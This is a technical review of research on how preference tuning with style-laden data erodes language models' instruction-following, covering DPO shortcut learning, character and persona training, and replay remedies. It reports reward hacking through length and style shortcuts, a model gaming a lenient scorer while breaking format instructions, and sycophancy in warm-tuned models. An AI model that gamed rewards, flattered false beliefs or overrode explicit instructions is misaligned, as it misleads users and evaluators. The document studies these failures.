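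Some of the five pairs did worse than others. For those four models, the two OLMo 2 pairs raised IFEval by 4.7 and 1.8 points on average, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs by 1.0 at most. The OLMo 2 pairs are also the only ones with almost no difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. With only five pairs this could be a coincidence, but it's what one would expect if a length shortcut caused some of the harm.

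#### Signs of a shortcut

During training, reward accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on single-pair data than on the original data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model gets better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones without getting better at the tasks. But accuracy on the original data might have been lower even without reward hacking, because a judge choosing between two similar responses produces noisy labels, which are harder to predict.

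The agreement rate Geng and colleagues measured gives a rough way to separate the two. A model that judged quality exactly as GPT-4o does would be right on about 80 percent of their size-labeled pairs. Accuracy well above that would have to come from something else, such as memorized pairs or the generators' habits.

Curci and colleagues trained a formatting classifier that ignored length, and its results also point to a shortcut. Its AUROC (50 percent is guessing, 100 percent is perfect separation) was 83 percent for an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and 100 percent for another pair that the researchers picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

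Both figures come from answers to grade-school mathematics problems, where models have distinctive ways of marking the final answer. They don't measure how separable the responses were on prompts with explicit constraints. There is no matching figure for the original data, so the classifier results can't show that the original data was any less separable.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Curci and colleagues didn't intervene on style. They considered it impractical because the relevant features vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance. Style also wasn't the only thing that changed between the two datasets. The original used many generators and a judge to rank their responses, while the replacements used two generators and ranked by a rule about size, so either the generators or the ranking could account for the gap.

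Single-pair data was also more sensitive to training settings. A learning rate of one in a million was acceptable for the original data but often caused severe losses with single-pair data, which frequently gave its best results at a tenth of that rate. The researchers extended their search to lower rates to test the new data fairly, but not for all of the early runs. This sensitivity fits the proof by Geng and colleagues, in which a wide gap between the teachers reduces the safe amount of training. *Olmo 3* likewise reports that stopping early was important for good results.

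### Adding generators without a judge

If the problem comes from using one model to write all the chosen responses and another to write all the rejected ones, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this with two pools of models. The smaller pool had seven models from the earlier pairs. Three large ones wrote only chosen responses, and four smaller ones wrote only rejected responses. For the larger pool, they sorted nine models into high, middle and low tiers by their scores on IFEval, mathematics and code. For each prompt, they drew two tiers, picked a model from each, and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

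| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators, tiered | Original data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +2.3 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.7 | +8.0 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | −0.1 | +0.1 | +9.1 | +13.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.0 | +0.6 | +2.3 | +3.1 |

On IFEval, all four models did better with nine generators than with a single pair, and each recovered well over half of the gain from the original data. The benefit was smaller across all seven benchmarks. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral. All four average gains were still smaller than those from the original data.

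Curci and colleagues credit the variety of generators for the improvement. This is doubtful, because three of the four models show no real improvement in the seven-generator column. Going from seven generators to nine adds little variety, and the design also changed in two other ways.

One difference is that the middle-tier models in the larger pool wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected responses in others, while each model in the smaller pool wrote only chosen or only rejected responses. Such a pool can still have a consistent style gap between chosen and rejected responses. According to the formula that links style rates to label prediction, only the average gap affects how well style predicts the label, and having the same models write both kinds of response shrinks that average.

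The other is that the gap in instruction-following grew. The tiers were based partly on IFEval scores, and the low tier included models that scored as low as 16 percent. On average, the chosen generator scored about 30 points higher on IFEval than the rejected one, compared with 4 points in the Gemma 2 pair used earlier. The researchers point out that no test questions leaked into the training data, but the pairs probably contained many more cases in which only the chosen response obeyed the prompt. That alone could raise IFEval scores, regardless of style.

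Using many generators can also be unnecessary. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of building preference data for safety training, using six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the tuned models gave harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

| Source of the responses | Harmful answers, average of six models |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (chosen) and the trained model (rejected) | 54% |
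| Eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 22% |
| The trained model only, ranked by a reward model | 14% |

With GPT-4o on one side and the trained model on the other, the loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier separated the two sides almost perfectly. A pool of eleven models was much safer. Using a single author for both sides was safer still, and it removes the authorship shortcut entirely, because the author can't reveal the label if it's always the same. (The first row also lacks the reward model's ranking, so authorship isn't the only difference.)

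Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut in a similar dataset, which paired human-approved responses (chosen) with the model's own (rejected). Matching average lengths changed the harmful rate from 51 to 49 percent, removing stray formatting raised it to 60, and matching relevance brought it to 53. With 100 test prompts, the changes from matching length and relevance are well within noise. Length and formatting are easy to measure, but correcting them may leave most of an author's habits in place. The study didn't test instruction-following, and the choice of data made little difference on its five general benchmarks.

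### Which differences within a pair help

A developer can't tell what a particular pair teaches just from knowing which models wrote the responses. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the generator-level delta, the gap in ability between the two models, from the sample-level delta, the gap in quality between the two responses in one pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and had a judge model score each response for factual grounding, overall strategy, coherence between steps, accurate calculation and lack of padding.

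When the same weak model wrote the rejected responses and stronger and stronger models wrote the chosen ones, the gap between the judge's scores for the two widened on all five measures. For step coherence, it grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Mathematics results hardly changed, perhaps because the trained model was already good at mathematics, but science and coding results improved steadily.

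In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, it made little difference whether the final answers were correct. A single model wrote all the responses, and the researchers built four datasets from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers in the preferred and rejected responses. Training on any of the four raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the preferred answers were incorrect and the rejected ones correct. They conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But swapping the labels should reverse what the model learns from the pairs, and accuracy rose both ways. Some of the gain may not depend on the labels, or differences of a point may be noise.

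Selecting pairs by their sample-level delta reduced the amount of data needed. On hard mathematics problems, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest deltas came within 0.65 points of training on the full set of 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable measure for selecting pairs, but 87 percent of its top 1,000 pairs were also in the top 1,000 for strategy, so their effects are hard to separate. The comparison was with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

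Lee and colleagues did not measure style or instruction-following, but their distinction between generator-level and sample-level deltas is useful for both. It explains how Qwen3 32B could score 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on IFEval and still be a poor source of preference data for teaching instruction-following. The generator-level delta was large, but the sample-level delta for instruction-following was zero in any pair where both responses followed the prompt's instructions.

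### Where the two sides agree and conflict

Much of the dispute comes from averaging over benchmarks. On IFEval, datasets of judged responses from many models beat single-pair data by 0.8 and 1.8 points in the two full-scale comparisons by Geng and colleagues, and by 0.8 to 17 points in all 27 comparisons by Curci and colleagues. Single-pair data can match these larger datasets on average by scoring higher on other benchmarks. For example, it scored 3.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 in the Tülu experiment.

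The overall averages are harder to reconcile. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with OLMo 2 models, training on data from a single pair raised the average by 5.0 points, slightly more than training on the judged data did. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, single pairs lowered the average by 0.14 points, while the judged data raised it by 4.80. The first group trained a 7B model and the second a 1B model, and they used different generators and related but different sets of prompts. Nobody has trained the second group's models on data from the Qwen 2.5 pair that worked for the first group.

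The strength of the model that wrote the rejected responses may explain some of the conflict. In the successful Tülu run, that model averaged 45.8 on the benchmarks and the trained model averaged 57.2, so training pushed the model away from answers worse than its own. In two of the five pairs for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a more fully trained version of the same model that scores 67 percent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 52 percent for OLMo2-1B-SFT. Training on those two pairs pushed OLMo2-1B-SFT away from answers better than its own, much as in the 72B-over-32B pairing that failed for Geng and colleagues, and produced two of its three worst overall results.

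The open character-training recipe described earlier avoids this problem because the trained model writes its own rejected responses. But a different model writes all the chosen responses, in character, and this same arrangement did worst in the safety experiments.

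## Reports from models tuned to a constitution, a character or a house style

Published results don't show whether that arrangement also weakens instruction-following, because developers who tune a model to a constitution, a character or a house style usually change several things at once, and few of them run a test such as IFEval afterwards. Their reports can still show which stage of a real pipeline caused a problem, and sometimes it wasn't DPO.

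### Repetition that began before DPO

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. In this method, a model rewrites its own harmful answers to follow written principles. Zhang first fine-tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, a general instruction-following dataset, and then on 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions. To make 5,000 training pairs for DPO, Zhang had the resulting model answer such questions twice and GPT-4o pick the less harmful answer.

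| | Before both stages | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| Success rate of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |

The final model sometimes repeated its closing lines. In one example, it offered further help and wished the user a great day, then did so again and again with small variations. Zhang traced this to the fine-tuning stage before DPO, where many of the revised answers ended in strings of repeated emojis. On this account, the model learned to repeat whatever came at the end of an answer, including whole sentences, and the repetition was not a polite house style that DPO had pushed too far.

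That explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by removing the emojis and training again. DPO may also have contributed. GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer, and an answer with five farewells is no more harmful than an answer with one, so the labels did little to discourage the repetition. The table doesn't show how much each stage contributed, because the "before" model is the one trained on Alpaca-GPT4 and there is no score for the model between fine-tuning and DPO.

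The lower MT-Bench scores have several possible causes besides style. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with a follow-up. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the first-turn drop is well within noise, and the second-turn drop is about twice its standard error. The second-turn score may have fallen more because the model sees its first answer when it writes the second, and a first answer that ends in a loop makes another loop more likely. Both later training stages also used only harmful questions, so the model may have lost some skill at ordinary conversation.

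It may also have learned to avoid answering. One training prompt was a question about which bank robbers had been most effective at getting away with it. GPT-4o preferred a response that declined to answer because the question would need "an immense amount of research" over one that warned that robbery is a serious crime. In the text Zhang prints, neither response names a robber. A model trained on many such pairs could score lower on MT-Bench even if it had no particular style.

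Zhang suggests that larger models are robust enough to avoid this kind of collapse, since the original 52-billion-parameter model didn't show it. The two projects differ in much more than size, though, and Bai and colleagues found that their larger model added stock reassurances when they over-trained it.

### A selection rule that required longer answers

The clearest report of a preference dataset teaching a model to override an instruction comes from a project to make Qwen3 models reason in Cantonese. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters. They first added Cantonese knowledge and merged in the instruction-following ability of an existing chat model. Supervised fine-tuning then damaged the models' reasoning. The 8B model often left its reasoning block empty, and the 30B model often got stuck in loops. They used DPO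 to try to repair this.

| | After merging | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark average, 8B | 69.51 | 48.99 | 59.18 | 62.80 |
| Benchmark average, 30B | 74.36 | 61.90 | 64.17 | 73.16 |
| Answers that are only a letter | 99% | 70% | 10% | – |

The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions, and its system prompt instructs the model to return only the letter of its answer. After DPO, about nine answers in ten broke that instruction, yet both averages went up. This is possible because the scoring program checks for a letter at the start of the response, so "B, because the tenant gave notice" still gets the mark if B is correct.

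The 30B model's gain also reflected little general improvement in its answers. Its MMLU score rose by 15.93 points, mostly because fewer responses hit the length limit, while its scores in the other four categories changed by between −2.30 and +0.50 points.

Cheng and colleagues blame the way they selected pairs. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them. A formula combined those scores with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and the answer. The chosen answer was the one the formula ranked highest among those longer than the rejected answer. For the 30B model, chosen answers averaged 1,861 tokens and rejected ones 880, not counting the reasoning.

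So comparing the lengths of the two answers was enough to identify the chosen response in every pair, which made length a perfect shortcut in the sense used in the theory section. Accuracy on held-out pairs reached 99.2 percent for the 8B model and 92.6 percent for the 30B model, and Cheng and colleagues remark that both runs would count as successful judging by the training curves.

The judge could do little to counteract the rule. It scored answers on relevance, completeness and the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they obeyed the prompt's limits, and its instructions reserved the top mark for completeness for an "exhaustive" answer. The judge also received only the user's last message. About one prompt in seven came with a system message, and the most common one asked for a list in plain text with no headings. An answer could ignore the system message without losing points. The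 benchmark also puts its letter-only instruction in the system message, where the training labels had never rewarded compliance.

Cheng and colleagues give the Hong Kong law questions as an example of the damage. The 30B model's score on them dropped from 89.29 to 77.38 percent, or from 75 correct answers out of 84 to 65. They attribute the drop to the 29 responses that didn't start with an option letter. But only 55 responses did start with one, and 65 counted as correct, so the scoring program must have accepted at least 10 of the 29. Formatting could account for the whole drop, but these figures don't prove that the model still chose the right option as often as before.

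The design also leaves other explanations open. Cheng and colleagues ran each stage once per model and never repeated DPO without the length rule. The share of bare-letter answers had already fallen from 99 to 70 percent during fine-tuning, before DPO lowered it further. DPO also rewarded longer reasoning, and a model that learns to explain more in its reasoning block might explain more in its answers too.

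This last possibility is hard to rule out for the 8B model, because 88.1 percent of its pairs contrasted a response that had reasoning with one that had none. Only 1.3 percent of the 30B model's pairs did. The law example comes from the 30B model, so the length of the answers is the more likely cause there.

One test prompt asked for a translation and said no explanation was needed. Before DPO, the 8B model returned only the translation. After DPO, it began with "no problem, this can be put into Cantonese as follows".

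### Is character training a counterexample?

Maiya and colleagues report that the open character-training recipe has little or no effect on general ability. This is surprising because the teacher writes every chosen response in character and the student writes every rejected one.

Their recipe also has features that might limit the damage. The prompts combine LIMA, a small set of general questions, with new prompts related to the character. The teacher answers the LIMA questions in character too, so including them isn't the same as mixing in ordinary data. The loss adds two terms to DPO's. One penalizes the model for moving its token probabilities away from the reference model's, and the other rewards it for making the chosen response itself more likely, which plain DPO doesn't require. Maiya and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the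 original weights unchanged. After DPO, they fine-tuned each model on 12,000 texts that it had written in character, including letters to its former self and conversations with a copy of itself.

They tested three of their eleven characters on five benchmarks. One is loving, one cares about the flourishing of humanity, and one is deliberately malicious. The table shows the average of the five scores.

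| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

The malicious character's losses may be by design, since its constitution calls for misleading advice. For the other two characters, the averages are fairly steady, but some individual scores changed more. Llama's score fell on all five tests with both characters, usually by a point or two. Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, which is several standard errors, and gained more than 10 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

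The bigger problem is that these benchmarks only compare the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, and mark it right if the correct one is the most probable. The model doesn't write anything, so one that would give three warm paragraphs when asked for one letter could still get full marks. The Cantonese benchmark also asked multiple-choice questions, but the model had to write its answer, which made the failure visible.

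Maiya and colleagues ran one test in which an instruction conflicted with the trained style. They added requests such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts, then used a classifier to check whether the model stayed in character. On average, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that got their character from a system prompt. Maiya and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted characters that users couldn't easily dislodge.

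The result is ambiguous evidence about instruction-following. The example they give goes on to include a request for a response that feels true to the model's "real identity", and a model whose default character is now poetic might reasonably answer that in verse. A clearer test would have been to ask models with the poetic and sarcastic characters to reply in plain prose of under 20 words.

So the recipe may preserve instruction-following, but nobody has shown that it does. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the small adapters may explain the steady scores, but they didn't train a version without them or without the added penalties, so the results don't show which of these protections matters. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a later paper, also leaves instruction-following unmeasured, since it tests general ability with MMLU-Redux and GPQA, which cover knowledge and reasoning.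 It does include a control model trained on an unrelated persona, which helps to separate the effect of one character from that of character training in general.

Other evidence on trained characters is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes can do harm. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. Training a model to change its manner can therefore change the substance of its answers, but the study measured reliability, not how well the models followed instructions.

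Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no significant change on IFEval after tuning with their main method against sycophancy. The original model passed 82.3 percent of prompts under the strict rules, and the four tuned versions passed between 80.8 and 82.3 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the test could have missed a small loss. Their training also changed how often the model sides with the user, which rarely conflicts with a word limit or a ban on commas. Tuning a model to write warm essays would create such conflicts far more often.

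### The same cost without any training

A model can get worse at following instructions without any change to its weights. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had given the model a role. It ran each task with and without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both versions. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every constraint under strict scoring.

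| Model | No persona | Persona | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9 | 52.4 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3 | 53.4 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3 | 53.2 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | −30.1 |

These losses are several times larger than the 4.5-point drop in the *Olmo 3* development run. Adjusting for response length left the effect almost unchanged, so the personas didn't cause it just by making the models write more. The models mostly got worse at following constraints on the content of the response, while their compliance with constraints on its outer structure changed comparatively little. For most models, the persona also had benefits, including deeper expert content and more complete plans and documents.

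Some of the loss may come from the particular prompts rather than from how models handle personas in general. The eight models score between 74.9 and 89.4 without a persona, but between 52.4 and 60.1 with one. That narrower range would make sense if some combinations of role and constraint were hard for every model. The study removed constraints that conflicted with the task, but a constraint can suit a task and still clash with a role, as in its example of asking a cardiologist for a clinical guideline without commas. The conversations also ran for up to five turns, and after the first turn the versions with and without a persona had different histories, so later differences don't come from the role alone.

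*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut. At the start, the models followed general instructions less well with a character than without one. In conversations about the character, this gap closed as the models' responses became more like the ones they gave without a character. By the final round, the number of word patterns that distinguished responses with a character from those without one had dropped by 41 percent.

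This suggests that the loss in instruction-following depends on how strongly the model expresses the character at that moment. But a judge model scored the general instructions by comparing each response with a reference answer, and it may have marked answers down for sounding like HAL, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. On IFBench, where a program checks compliance, models in character were less accurate than the baseline in most rounds, but their scores fluctuated and most of the changes over time weren't significant.

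The two studies also had different results for model size. In *Persistent Personas?*, larger models had smaller gaps, but in the November study, the largest Qwen model lost more than any other in its family.

### A habit or a lost ability

The persona results show that expressing a style can be enough to lower compliance, but not that this is what happens in a tuned model. A tuned model may follow instructions as well as before except when they conflict with its new style, or the training may have weakened its ability to follow instructions. A developer might be able to fix the first problem with a line in the system prompt, while the second needs more training.

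The Llama model's endless farewells look like damage of the second kind, since no style guide asks for them. The Cantonese models' behavior looks more like habit, because writing a single letter is easy and they had done it 99 percent of the time after merging. Neither study tested this by asking the tuned model to drop the habit. Reinforcement learning later raised the 30B model's benchmark average by almost 9 points, but that stage included new instruction-following exercises, so it could have restored a lost ability or suppressed a habit.

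A direct test would give the same checkable instructions to the original model and the tuned model, each with and without a system prompt that changes its style. Suppose the original model passes 80 percent of them, and 68 percent when a system prompt tells it to play the character. Suppose the model tuned to that character passes 62 percent, and 77 percent when a system prompt tells it to answer plainly. In this made-up case, 12 of the 18 lost points would appear without any tuning, and a prompt could recover 15 of them. That would leave at most 3 points to attribute to lost ability.

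The two estimates may differ because a tuned model may express the character more strongly than a prompted one. The character classifier from Maiya and colleagues could help match how strongly the two models express it. They also published their models and training data, and their study compares prompted and trained versions of each character, so most of the materials for this test exist.

If a model follows instructions less well whenever it is in character, a trained character could be worse than a prompted one over a long conversation, because a prompted character fades and compliance with general instructions can recover as it does. Maiya and colleagues designed their second training stage to make the character last. In one test, the original Llama model wrote the first reply in its normal voice and the trained model continued from there. The classifier recognized the character with an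 F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.95 after the second stage, up from 0.79 after DPO alone.

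## Trials of mixing original and general data back in

A trained character can last longer than a prompted one, so a developer who wants to limit where it appears has to do much of that work during training. An obvious remedy is to mix in data that lacks the style, but that can mean several things, and one of them is likely to make the problem worse.

Suppose the prompt "Is a tomato a fruit? Answer in one word" originally had two candidate responses, "Yes" and "It is, botanically speaking", and a generator later added a warm three-paragraph essay.

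| Mixture | Chosen response | Rejected response | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | "Yes" | "It is, botanically speaking" | Keeping to the limit |
| Styled-over-original pair | The warm essay | "Yes" | The style, here even against the limit |
| General replay | The model's earlier answer to some other prompt | Usually none | Answering such prompts as before |

An original pair ranks two ordinary responses, neither in the new style, so the model has to use other differences to tell them apart. A styled-over-original pair ranks a styled response above an original one, so style alone is enough to tell them apart. These pairs are easy to make because the original response already exists and no judge is needed to label them. Although they contain original data, they all reward the style, and when the style conflicts with a prompt's instruction, they also reward breaking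 the instruction.

Replay uses different prompts. It usually doesn't compare responses, so it can preserve the model's earlier behavior but can't teach the model to put following instructions ahead of warmth.

### Original pairs in the two-feature example

In the theory section's two-feature example, every chosen response had the style, half the pairs also differed in compliance, and the linearized solution put all the weight on style. A variant of this example replaces half of that data with original pairs that differ by 1 in compliance and not at all in style.

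| Kind of pair | Share of data | Difference in compliance | Difference in style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Styled, only the chosen response complies | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Styled, both responses comply | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Original | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The average difference is now μ = (0.75, 0.5), and the equilibrium equations are

```
0.75·θ̃_c + 0.25·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 0.75
0.25·θ̃_c + 0.50·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 0.50
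```

The solution is (2/β)(0.8, 0.6), which gives compliance more weight than style. With β = 0.1, the weights are 16 for compliance and 12 for style. When a prompt forbids the style, tuning now multiplies the odds of a plain reply over a warm one by e^4, or about 55. Tuning on the styled data alone divided those odds by 485 million. On an ordinary prompt, where both replies comply, tuning still multiplies the odds of the warm one by e^12, or about 160,000, so the model keeps its warm style.

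If original pairs make up a share q of the data, the same algebra gives

```
θ̃_c = (2/β) · 4q / (1 + 3q)        θ̃_s = (2/β) · (1 + q) / (1 + 3q)
```

The last two columns below show how far tuning shifts the log-odds when β = 0.1.

| Share of original pairs | Compliance weight (× 2/β) | Style weight (× 2/β) | Toward a plain reply, style forbidden | Toward the style, ordinary prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
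| 0 | 0 | 1 | −20 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.85 | −11 | 17 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 13 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.53 | 8 | 11 |

The two weights are equal when original pairs make up a third of the data. Pairs that differ only in compliance are then as common as pairs that differ only in style, so the two features play symmetrical roles and the break-even point is the same for the exact loss. Above that share, compliance stays ahead throughout training, and its lead in the reward margin approaches ln(2q/(1 − q)). For an even mix, this limit is about 0.69. With β = 0.1, a lead of that size multiplies the odds of the plain reply over the warm one by about 1,000 when the prompt forbids warmth.

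The example overstates the effect of original pairs because it assumes that all of them differ in compliance. Most real prompts set no explicit limit, so both candidates usually comply. If only one original pair in five differs in compliance and the rest are uninformative, original pairs have to make up about 71 percent of the data to break even. A developer can get the same effect from a much smaller share by selecting pairs in which one candidate broke an instruction.

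Original pairs that vary in style have a larger effect. Suppose the better response has the target style in half of the original pairs and the worse response has it in the other half. With an even mix, the solution becomes (2/β)(0.91, 0.27). These pairs are direct evidence that the style doesn't determine which response is better. They also reduce the style more on ordinary prompts, where the log-odds shift toward it drops from 12 to about 5.

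Styled-over-original pairs move the weights the other way. If they make up half the data and both responses in them always comply, three quarters of all pairs differ only in style. The linearized solution already relied entirely on style, so it can't get worse, but the effect is visible with the exact loss. By the time style contributes 2 to the margin, compliance contributes only about 0.4, half as much as with the styled data alone.

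### Teacher responses over originals

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used pairs of this kind for summarization. It tested how well models tuned in one domain perform in another, for example when they learn from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarize news articles. In some runs, the preference pairs for the news articles had a larger teacher model's summary as the chosen response and the dataset's original reference summary as the rejected one.

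DPO on these pairs worked well by the usual measure. A judge preferred the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries to the human-written references 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for a model tuned only on Reddit data. But the summaries had become uniform. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author" describes or advises. This frame appeared in about 10 percent of the tuned model's summaries and about 0.2 percent of the human-written ones. When the model summarized the same article 16 times, the summaries were also far more alike in meaning than those of the Reddit-tuned DPO model. A diversity score based on their average similarity was at most 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the Reddit-tuned model.

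The preference pairs can't be the only cause, because the model had also imitated the teacher's summaries before DPO. The teacher used the same frame in 10.5 percent of its own summaries, so the student copied this habit without exaggerating it, unlike the model that went from three bold sections to 81. The experiment didn't test explicit instructions, but it does show that including original responses in a preference dataset doesn't protect against a new style if those responses are always the rejected ones.

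Karouzos and colleagues also mixed the two domains' original data, but at the imitation stage before preference tuning. Every run below then used the same DPO pairs, drawn from human preferences about Reddit summaries. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Summaries imitated before DPO | Reddit | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit only | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| News only | 67.8 | 56.8 |
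| Both, mixed | 87.7 | 68.5 |
| News first, then Reddit | 91.9 | 65.6 |

Mixing raised results on news by about 10 points and lowered them on Reddit by about 2, so the benefit of broader imitation data can last through a narrow DPO stage. Some specialization remained, though. OLMo 3 7B, trained with the same mixture, still scored 21 points lower on news than on Reddit.

### Early forms of replay

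Developers were using replay in preference tuning before DPO existed. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, the models' scores on several public language benchmarks fell. OpenAI then added some of the original pretraining objective to every update, so the models kept learning to predict general text while they trained on human preferences.

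Mixing original training data back in reduced the performance drops on every benchmark the developers tracked and barely changed how people rated the answers, though the model still trailed the untuned GPT-3 in translation and on two reading-comprehension tests. The developers also tried strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this worked less well than adding data that exercised the threatened abilities. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

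Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models to stop them from agreeing with users who were wrong. They mixed very narrow synthetic data with general instruction data in several ratios. In each synthetic example, an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a simple claim, such as one about whether a movie review was positive, and the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

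The best ratio depended on the test. On obviously wrong sums that the user endorsed, a 16 percent share of synthetic data was enough to change the behavior of the larger models. Raising the share further made little difference until no general data remained. On questions of opinion, general data diluted the intended effect. More synthetic data nearly always meant less sycophancy, and the biggest improvements came as its share rose from 66 to 83 percent and then to 100 percent. The final mix was five parts synthetic data to one part general data.

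With that mixture, scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points. Extra training on general data alone changed them by −3.6 to +0.7 points, so the synthetic data did no visible harm. Neither test measures how well a model follows limits on form or length.

Both projects took their general data from existing collections. Later studies have examined whose answers to replay and on which prompts, and have measured instruction-following directly.

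### InstructReplay

The most detailed comparison concerns supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on 9,600 questions and answers from engineering documents and on another 9,600 from biomedical articles published after the models' release, for a total of six settings.

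#### How short answers damaged the models

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered nearly everything briefly. Their median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and IFEval scores fell by 45 points on average. In the worst case, the score fell from 71 to 9 percent.

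This is the reverse of the tomato example, because the narrow style here was terseness. A model with that habit would easily answer in one word, but it struggled with nearly everything else. When asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase, one model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The response started with a capital P and wasn't really a letter.

Missed word counts explain little of the loss. The pass rate on length instructions fell from 59 to 48 percent, while the rate on format instructions, such as those asking for sections or lists, fell from 90 to 35 percent. On instructions requiring specific opening or closing phrases, it fell from 90 to 13 percent. A one-sentence answer leaves no room for sections, lists or added phrases.

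Across 60 tuned models, including those trained with various remedies, shorter replies relative to the original model went with larger losses on IFEval. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.77. On prompts that the original model had answered correctly, the tuned models failed about 20 percent of the time when their reply was close to the original length, 70 percent when it was less than a quarter as long, and 49 percent when it was more than 1.25 times as long. These figures pool different training methods, so they don't prove that length itself caused the failures, but they suggest that moving away from the original way of answering, toward shorter or longer replies, goes with failure.

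MMLU scores fell by only 0.4 points on average. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities of fixed answer options, as Maiya and colleagues did with their benchmarks, and the result shows how much such tests can miss.

#### The method

Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general prompts once. The prompts divide equally among instruction-following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, each batch contains as many of these saved answers as new facts, and the model minimizes

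```
L = L_facts + λ · L_replay,   with λ = 0.25
```

L_facts is the usual imitation loss on the factual answers. At each token of the saved answers, L_replay penalizes the model when its next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. The penalty covers the whole vocabulary, so the model has to preserve the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the token the original model generated.

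Several variants changed the replayed data. The table shows averages over the six settings. The decline is the average drop in score over five general benchmarks, with gains counted as zero.

| What the model replays | Change in IFEval | Average decline | Reply length, relative to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 0.11 |
| The factual answers themselves | −43.3 | 20.6 | 0.19 |
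| Text that the original model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 0.62 |
| General prompts with the dataset's answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
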